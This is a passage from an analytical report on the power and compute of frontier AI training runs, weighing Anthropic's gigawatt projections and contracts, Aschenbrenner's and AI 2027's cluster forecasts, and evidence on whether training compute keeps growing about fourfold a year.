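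Competition could also explain why Anthropic keeps its assumptions secret. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the company warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing but also compete with it, and that they could learn about its computing needs and use this in their own strategies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Publishing an estimate of the compute and length of its next run would give every competitor the same information.

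But Anthropic gave these figures to the government while asking it for help. In March, it asked for faster permits and transmission approvals, and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad. In July, it proposed leasing federal land for data centres and, as a last resort, using national security powers to make utilities connect them. The case for these measures is stronger if AI seems to need more power sooner. Overestimating would also do Anthropic little harm, since it could use any extra power for inference. And if no 5 GW run took place in 2028, the company could say that its condition had not been met.

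The change between March and July is some evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Anthropic more than halved its figure for 2027 while asking for much the same help, and its own sources would have allowed an estimate higher than 50 GW. However, a later date also helps the case for new policies, because officials could do very little in 2025 to get a 5 GW site running by 2027. The revision doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

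Contracts are better evidence of what a company expects, because it has to pay for them. But a contract usually covers a company's total capacity, and developers don't disclose how much of it they intend to use for a single training run.

### What Anthropic has said and signed since

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. It repeated that American AI would need at least 50 GW and wrote that training a single frontier model would require gigawatts, but it replaced the years 2027 and 2028 with "over the next several years" and "soon". Anthropic may have become less confident in the schedule, or it may have just simplified the wording for a general audience.

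Two months later, Anthropic signed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW. This matches the figure in its projections, but Anthropic (2026) says the capacity is for both training and running Claude, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026. Anthropic also agreed with Google and the chip designer Broadcom on "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* puts Broadcom's share at 3.5 GW. In July, Anthropic added a deal for up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

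By October 2026, Anthropic had contracted about 15 GW in total. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) cites a projection of Anthropic's capacity from the construction newsletter Measured AI. That projection can be compared with the training runs Anthropic projected in July 2025.

| Year | Anthropic's total capacity | Projected run | Run as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | | |
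| 2026 | 5 GW | | |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 2 GW | 21% |
| 2028 | More than 15 GW | 5 GW | Up to 33% |

The projected runs would therefore fit within Anthropic's total capacity in both years. According to Parekh, Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If Anthropic divided its power the same way in 2028, training of all kinds would get at least 10 GW, enough for a 5 GW run and another 5 GW for experiments and smaller models.

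Forlini reports financial commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About half of that is due before the end of 2030. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such filings, so these figures deserve more trust than a projection in a policy paper. They make it very likely that Anthropic really expects to need many gigawatts.

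The capacity may not be ready on time. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the 15 GW to specific sites. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that leases worth $321.4 billion had been signed but had not started by 30 June.

Broadcom has raised the same concern. On its September earnings call, it indicated that Anthropic's demand would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). But its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it was forecasting, and wondered whether customers would install them on time. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan's forecast accounted for the availability of data centre sites.

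Anthropic has started to buy power equipment itself. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, reports that it committed $3.4 billion to buy and install 1.7 GW of gas generators, the largest such purchase by an AI company. The generators would supply about a third of the power for a 5 GW run. The purchase also suggests that Anthropic isn't relying on the faster grid connections it asked for in 2025.

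### Whether a 5 GW run in 2028 is still likely

Even with enough capacity, Anthropic might prefer to use it for customers. Parekh describes a planned 330 MW campus in Louisiana that could bring in about $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic used it entirely for inference, compared with about $200 million a month to lease the chips. Fifteen such campuses would draw about 5 GW. Using them for a 100-day training run would mean giving up roughly

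15 × $1.3 billion × 3.3 months ≈ $64 billion

in revenue, and paying about $10 billion for the chips. The true loss would probably be smaller, because so much extra inference would push prices down. But Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was only $11.6 billion, so at anything like these prices a 5 GW run would have to promise a very large improvement over a smaller one.

The single 5 GW data centre that Anthropic described in July 2025 also looks unlikely by 2028. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the largest known site that Anthropic has to itself, should reach about 2.3 GW of facility power that year, assuming Epoch AI's usual cooling ratio. That would be enough for the 2 GW run, but a year later than projected. Even OpenAI's planned Georgia site would fall well short of 5 GW. By Anthropic's estimate, a larger site for 2028 would have needed its permits by the end of 2026.

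A network of sites is more plausible and closer to how Anthropic has been acquiring capacity, from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and more than a dozen other companies. But these sites don't all use the same chips. New Carlisle has Amazon's Trainium chips and the Louisiana campus will have Google's TPUs, and splitting one run between different chip designs is harder than linking sites that use the same one. If Anthropic does train a model with 5 GW in 2028, it will most likely use several TPU sites, since Broadcom expects Anthropic's demand for TPUs to reach 10 GW that year. Such a run would resemble the "networked computing clusters" in Anthropic's March 2025 submission, but would come a year later than the company first projected.

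## Essays that forecast clusters of 10 to 100 GW

Anthropic's projections end at 5 GW in 2028. Two widely read works about the future of AI forecast higher figures. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts a 10 GW training cluster in 2028 and a 100 GW cluster in 2030. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario, the leading AI company has about 10 GW by December 2027.

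Aschenbrenner's figures are for one cluster, and Dean's 10 GW is for all the power a company uses. Neither is an estimate for a single training run, although Dean published enough detail to calculate how much power his runs would draw.

### Tenfold growth every two years

Aschenbrenner's forecast is a table in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which he describes as rough back-of-the-envelope work.

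| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of cluster | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

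The first row is the cluster that trained GPT-4. OpenAI finished that run in August 2022, reportedly on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so the cluster equals roughly 10,000 H100s. Aschenbrenner had estimated that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x (10^0.5), so he multiplied the cluster by ten every two years. Epoch AI measures faster growth in training compute, at 4.2x a year, so unusually fast compute growth doesn't explain his high power figures.

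He forecast clusters rather than single training runs because a developer needs compute for preliminary experiments, failed runs and other models as well as its main run. In a footnote, he called distributed training a key uncertainty and noted that the power would be much easier to find if it were spread over 100 locations instead of one.

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He extrapolated the trend to a trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster by 2030, which developers might use for systems beyond AGI, or for AGI itself if it turned out to be harder to build than he expected.

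### Constant power per H100-equivalent

Every row of the table uses 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which Aschenbrenner rounded down from the SemiAnalysis figure of 1,400 watts for an H100 and its share of the data centre. He expected some further efficiency gains but thought they would be limited once chips were fully specialised for AI and used the fewest possible bits per number. Cooling, networking and storage would still need power.

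Ten thousand GPT-4 clusters would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, but he reached $1 trillion by assuming that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year. In the table, chips therefore become cheaper per unit of computing but no more energy-efficient.

Epoch AI estimates that the most widely used AI chips have become about 40% more efficient each year. One kilowatt is a fair starting point for 2026, since the two largest sites use roughly 850 and 1,270 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. Four years of 40% gains then give

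100 million × 1,000 watts ÷ 1.4⁴ ≈ 26 GW

for the 2030 cluster, or about 5% of American electricity production. The same correction reduces the 2028 cluster from 10 GW to 5 GW. Even 26 GW is well above the 16 GW at the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest run.

Recent data centre costs also point to a lower figure. Aschenbrenner's estimate of $1 trillion for 100 GW works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, but Epoch AI's later rule of thumb is about $30 billion. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 33 GW, and a 100 GW cluster costs about $3 trillion.

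Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection about efficiency, writing that if chips unexpectedly became much more efficient, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives this view some support. Using newer data, it finds that a data centre of the scale expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

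But this reply is inconsistent with the growth trend used to produce the table. If efficiency improves 40% a year, a 100 GW cluster in 2030 would equal 384 million H100s, so computing capacity would have to grow 4.4x a year from 2026 instead of 3.2x. If capacity grows 3.2x a year, the cluster needs 26 GW. Reaching 100 GW requires either faster growth than Aschenbrenner projected or almost no improvement in efficiency.

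### The case for trillion-dollar spending

Aschenbrenner argued that companies would keep building larger clusters as long as each one earned enough to justify the next. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. At that pace it would pass $10 billion by early 2025, and he thought a large technology company could reach about $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026. To show that this was possible, he calculated that Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year if a third of Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers bought an AI add-on for $100 a month.

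He argued that the trillion-dollar cluster would pay for itself if AI could do even a fraction of white-collar work, because white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. If revenue fell short, he thought a government might fund the cluster for national security.

He expected worldwide AI investment to double every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He expected all AI in 2030 to use as much electricity as the United States produced when he was writing, and the largest cluster to use about a fifth of that amount.

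Aschenbrenner's historical comparisons support his investment forecasts for the earlier years better than those for the later ones. He put investment of $1 trillion a year at about 3% of American GDP, while the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4%. British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of a year's GDP, equivalent to $11 trillion for the United States today, but it was spread over a decade. His figure for 2030 alone is $8 trillion.

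*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) found that by mid-2026 investment was ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections and revenue was behind them. The revenue gap has since narrowed. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. If each company had about half, the leader was one doubling short of $100 billion, or about six months behind Aschenbrenner's schedule.

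### The waypoints for 2026 and 2028

Aschenbrenner's power forecast was accurate for its first two years. Colossus needed about 150 MW in 2024, compared with 100 MW in the table, and about 300 MW in 2025, compared with 316 MW on Aschenbrenner's path. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described Colossus as the largest fully operational single cluster outside Google. In 2026 both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle passed 1 GW, one with more computing capacity than his million H100-equivalents and the other with less.

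No known training run has come close to 1 GW. Grok 4 probably needed no more than about 220 MW, so that figure holds only for clusters, which is what Aschenbrenner was forecasting.

The 2028 waypoint of 10 GW looks much too high for a single site. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned, should have 2.3 GW of IT power, less than a quarter of that. The shortfall in computing is smaller. At the 440 watts per H100-equivalent implied by Meta's plans for Hyperion, 2.3 GW would support about 5 million H100-equivalents, half the number in the table. A company could get closer to 10 GW by linking sites, as OpenAI might with its Stargate group in 2029.

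The last step is the hardest to defend because power would have to grow about 6x a year to get from Fairwater's 2.7 GW of facility power in mid-2028 to 100 GW two years later, compared with the recent 2.3x a year.

### Objections about gas, chips and lead times

Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed using natural gas instead. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate almost 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He estimated that 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and combined-cycle plants take about two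 years to build. He thought the real barriers were permits, regulation and companies' climate commitments, all of which Americans could change.

The estimate of 1,200 wells seems low. At the output per well that he assumed, they would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day, a third of the 36 billion that the two shale fields produced. By his conversion from gas to power, that would support only 50 to 83 GW. More drilling could close the gap, and he recognised that building enough turbines would be harder than finding the gas.

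Companies have since turned to gas much as he suggested. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion and that developers planned more than 250 GW of new American gas capacity. Many of those plants may never be built, and those that are will also serve other customers. RAND's baseline for all new American capacity by 2030 is 82 GW, which is less than this one cluster would need.

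Chip supply is a weaker objection. Aschenbrenner calculated that a year of leading-edge production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would be enough for the 2030 cluster, which he put at 100 million H100-equivalents. By his figures, TSMC had capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month on its two most advanced processes, and each wafer yields about 35 H100s, which comes to 105 million chips a year. Better chips would reduce the number of wafers needed. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single run in 2030 could have between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's figure.

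TSMC has other customers, though, and the largest cluster would take only part of the AI chips. Aschenbrenner expected the industry to need dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and more than $1 trillion in total, including memory and packaging. He thought the industry could build them but worried that TSMC wouldn't try, because the company expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year.

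Time may be a bigger problem than money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer investing $10 billion to $30 billion in compute has to wait two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant. At $300 billion, suppliers have to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years. Tenfold growth every two years would then require companies to order each cluster before the previous one had opened. Aschenbrenner expected them to do this, since they were already investing ahead of revenue and planning clusters years in advance. But to supply a cluster in 2030, a new chip factory would have to be under way by 2025 or 2026, when the largest sites were only reaching 1 GW.

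### The 10 GW company in *AI 2027*

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) started from the world's supply of AI chips and estimated how much of it one company would use. Dean expected the total to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25x a year. Chip production would grow 1.65x a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-speed memory, and better designs would contribute another 1.35x. The leading company's share would rise from 5–10% to 15–20%, because investors would favour the companies with the best models and the fastest-growing revenue.

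Unlike Aschenbrenner, Dean assumed that power per H100-equivalent would fall, from 1,000 watts for the chips of 2024 to 550 watts for those of 2027. Since older chips would stay in use, his world total of 62 GW works out at an average of 620 watts. The leading company's share would then draw

15 to 20 million × 620 watts ≈ 9 to 12 GW

which agrees with his figure of about 10 GW.

Dean didn't give the power of each training run, but it can be calculated from his other figures. Each estimate in the table is the world's stock of chips multiplied by the company's share, the fraction it uses for training, and the average power per chip in use at the time.

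| Model in the scenario | Training period | H100-equivalents used | Training compute | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 0.24 million | 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.25 GW |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 0.65 million | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.4 GW |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 2.3 million | 10²⁸ FLOP more | 1.4 GW |
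| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 2.9 million | 10²⁸ FLOP more | 1.8 GW |

The largest run in *AI 2027* would therefore draw less than 2 GW, under a fifth of the company's power. That is close to the 2 GW Anthropic projected for 2027 in its July report.

AI-driven research is one reason the share is so small. In the scenario, AI systems can do the work of human programmers from March 2027, and the company soon has too little computing to run all its AI researchers' experiments. Experiments grow from 6% of its computing in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, while training falls from 40% to 20%. Running the AI researchers takes only 6%. If training had stayed at 40%, the final run would draw about 3.6 GW.

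The automated researchers hardly affect the company's total power. Dean expected them to improve chip designs only slightly by the end of 2027, and he thought his estimates of chip supply and company shares were largely independent of the scenario. He was much less confident in his estimate of how the company would divide its computing, which he called a best guess.

### How the *AI 2027* forecast has held up

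The 10 GW figure looks realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, so either would need to nearly double its capacity in 2027 to reach 10 GW.

Dean was less accurate about the total. He expected AI data centres worldwide to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. He also expected the leading company to have about 9% of the world's AI computing by then, but OpenAI's 1.9 GW was only about 6% of Epoch AI's total. His overestimate of the leading company's share partly offset his underestimate of the total.

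The largest training runs have probably fallen behind the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it stressed that this was very uncertain because companies reveal so little. In the scenario, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 with eight times the estimated compute of Grok 4. The project also expected growth in training compute to slow.

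Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that overall AI progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in the earlier assessment. They had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 from the grading, so the higher score doesn't show that training runs had caught up. Halstead did say he had become more optimistic about AI investment since December.

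An obvious objection to the forecast is that it requires the leading company's revenue to grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. Dean cited an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which found that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be a record, but would fit the trend of the fastest-growing companies growing faster over time. So far the revenue forecast has been slightly low. OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, according to AI Futures Project, and the forecast was $18 billion.

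Dean pointed out that 50 GW of American AI would be only about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity in 2027, but he didn't examine whether companies could connect that much new demand in time.

He did expect chip supply to become a tighter limit after 2027. By then, AI would use up to 40% of TSMC's most advanced production, and a wafer shortage would slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe and AI, cites the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of 435 GW of worldwide AI capacity by 2030. *Compute Forecast* itself projects slower growth, to about 370 GW by 2031, mainly because of limited supplies of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. It says that forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project also assumes a slowdown.

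Under Dean's assumptions, even the 435 GW estimate would give a largest training run of about 17 GW, well below 100 GW. A company with 20% of the total would have 87 GW, and the run would draw a fifth of that.

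## Whether training compute will keep growing fourfold a year

Nearly all of these forecasts extend the same trend in training compute. EPRI's white paper assumes growth of 4.2x a year, the 2024 Epoch AI study 4.1x and the Institute for Progress about 5x, while Aschenbrenner used 3.2x. Over five years, growth of 5x a year produces about nine times as much compute as growth of 3.2x. The largest known runs stayed close to the 4.2x trend until mid-2025, but the largest known run of 2026 was probably about a third of the size the trend predicts.

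### How Epoch AI measured the trend

In mid-2024, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to the training compute of notable models in its database. A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, or many people use it. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. In a separate analysis, it found no statistically significant difference between the growth rates of the top 5, 10 and 15 models, so the choice of ten matters little.

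Other choices matter more:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo | Since 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo | Since 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Ten largest language models | Since mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) |

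AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that played the board game Go, used so much more training compute than other models of their time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Most of that compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI got the 4.2x a year cited in EPRI's paper by leaving both programs out, and recommended 4 to 5x a year as a summary of all its results. Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

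Growth in frontier training compute has slowed before, in about 2018. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that compute grew faster before then because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, while runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to expand.

As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year predicts 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The close fit is partly due to hindsight, though, because the data available in mid-2020 supported growth rates from 3x to 7x a year, which would have given predictions for March 2023 more than ten times apart.

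### Models with no published figures

Developers now publish so little about training compute that most recent figures are guesses. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, reports that most of the estimates in Epoch AI's database are indirect and can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the notable models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The companies already calculate these numbers for regulators.

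Missing models can only make the top ten's training compute look too low, because adding a large run would push out a smaller one. If the top ten of 2024 really used twice the recorded compute, growth since 2018 would have been about 4.7x a year instead of 4.2x. Errors in the estimates tend to make the top ten's compute look too high, because a model is more likely to enter the top ten if Epoch AI overestimates its compute than if it underestimates it.

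In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this limit includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

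### The largest models since GPT-4

The trend column starts from GPT-4 and grows 4.2x a year to each model's release date.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | 4.2x trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
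| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Less than 10²⁶ | 1 to 4 × 10²⁷ |

The range for Grok 3 is the compute that 100,000 H100s can deliver in 100 days using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which puts the model's pre-training compute at ten times that of GPT-4. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

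GPT-6 Astra is probably the largest known training run, ahead of Grok 4. Parekh cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and about 50 million times as many for Astra, or about 9 × 10²⁶. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training project and the first it had pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, at its Stargate site in Texas.

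The compute used in the largest known training run grew 45-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or 3.0x a year, but only 1.8-fold in the 14 months from Grok 4 to Astra. Astra would have needed 3.2 times its estimated compute to be on trend. It is quite possible that the estimate is off by that much or that a larger run was never disclosed, so the evidence for a slowdown is only suggestive. A training run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would need about 230 MW on H100s using 8-bit numbers, and less on newer chips.

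The training compute of Anthropic's largest models is harder to estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, points out in reply to backslashN that "most" allows exceptions. He guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that its successor will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If that successor appeared in mid-2027 and was the largest training run to date, the compute of the largest run would have grown 2.8x a year since GPT-4.

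Nesov had previously expected 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model of 2027. His new, lower estimate assumes training with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and by his figures Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. Both runs would therefore occupy about the same number of chips for the same time. Such differences in number format could explain part of any apparent slowdown in FLOP growth, with little effect on power.

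### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that continued the pattern would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 had very likely used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

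Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they began training reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

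OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time. It was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. On the estimates above, Astra used four to five times as much. But the episode showed that the best model is not always the one trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

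### Costs, data and competing uses

The cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. This is slower than compute because each operation has become cheaper. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at around $500 million. Growth of 2.4x a year from there leads to

$500 million × 2.4^4.5 ≈ $26 billion

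for the largest run at the start of 2030, and the ends of the interval give $11 billion and $81 billion.

The leading developers could already afford the central figure of $26 billion. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the $26 billion covers only the part of the hardware's life that the training run uses up, and somebody has to pay for the whole cluster first. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 10 GW cluster would cost $300 billion.

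In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors would hesitate to commit such sums all at once. It expected them to fund a larger cluster, see what the resulting products earned, and only then decide on the next. Spending has not followed that pattern so far. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Those rates can't last until 2030, since Anthropic would then be spending more than $4 trillion a year.

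Training data may run short as well. The usual approximation for a language model's training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are those the model uses for each token. Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time may learn best from about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 under an older rule. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and many of them are of poor quality.

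In this formula, the data requirement grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year if compute grows fourfold. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 2,800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion words and will grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio could triple the supply. This would bring the total to the equivalent of about 2,250 trillion words before filtering. Developers can also repeat data up to about five times with little loss, so a shortage seems more likely to reduce the benefit of large runs than to rule them out.

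A company can buy far more chips every year without training a larger model, because the chips have other uses. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It also reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run of its flagship model shrank.

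A newer reason growth could slow is that developers may deliberately hold back. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits that no model should cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

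Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A company could keep to such a limit and still put more compute into reinforcement learning. Because better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute, a fixed limit would allow only smaller and smaller pre-training runs.

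### Returns to scale and a new use for compute

Larger runs still produce better models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests this with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta's methods probably changed little over that period, so differences in performance mostly reflect scale. The relationship between their compute and benchmark scores predicts how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, and it improved at least that much. The model disappointed OpenAI because post-training offered similar gains for much less money.

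Scaling post-training adds little to total compute only while post-training is a small share of it. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training, the first two tenfold increases raise total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 and then 2 times the pre-training amount, but the third raises it to 11 times. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that such growth couldn't continue for much more than a year, after which developers would have to enlarge the whole run to keep scaling post-training. Reinforcement learning therefore gives developers a reason to use more compute, though they would still need enough chips to do so.

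AI companies increasingly have clusters large enough to keep up with the fourfold trend. If all of Colossus 2 had trained one model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, with the capacity it had reached by late November 2026, the run would have performed about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the estimate for Astra and about twice the trend value for that date. So a lack of large clusters doesn't explain why the record training run is behind the trend, and one company could catch up in 2027 if it chose to use its capacity this way.

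### Better algorithms and the size of runs

A developer can use a better algorithm, like a more efficient chip, either to save power or to train a larger model. Competition pushes developers to train the larger model as long as extra compute brings a worthwhile improvement.

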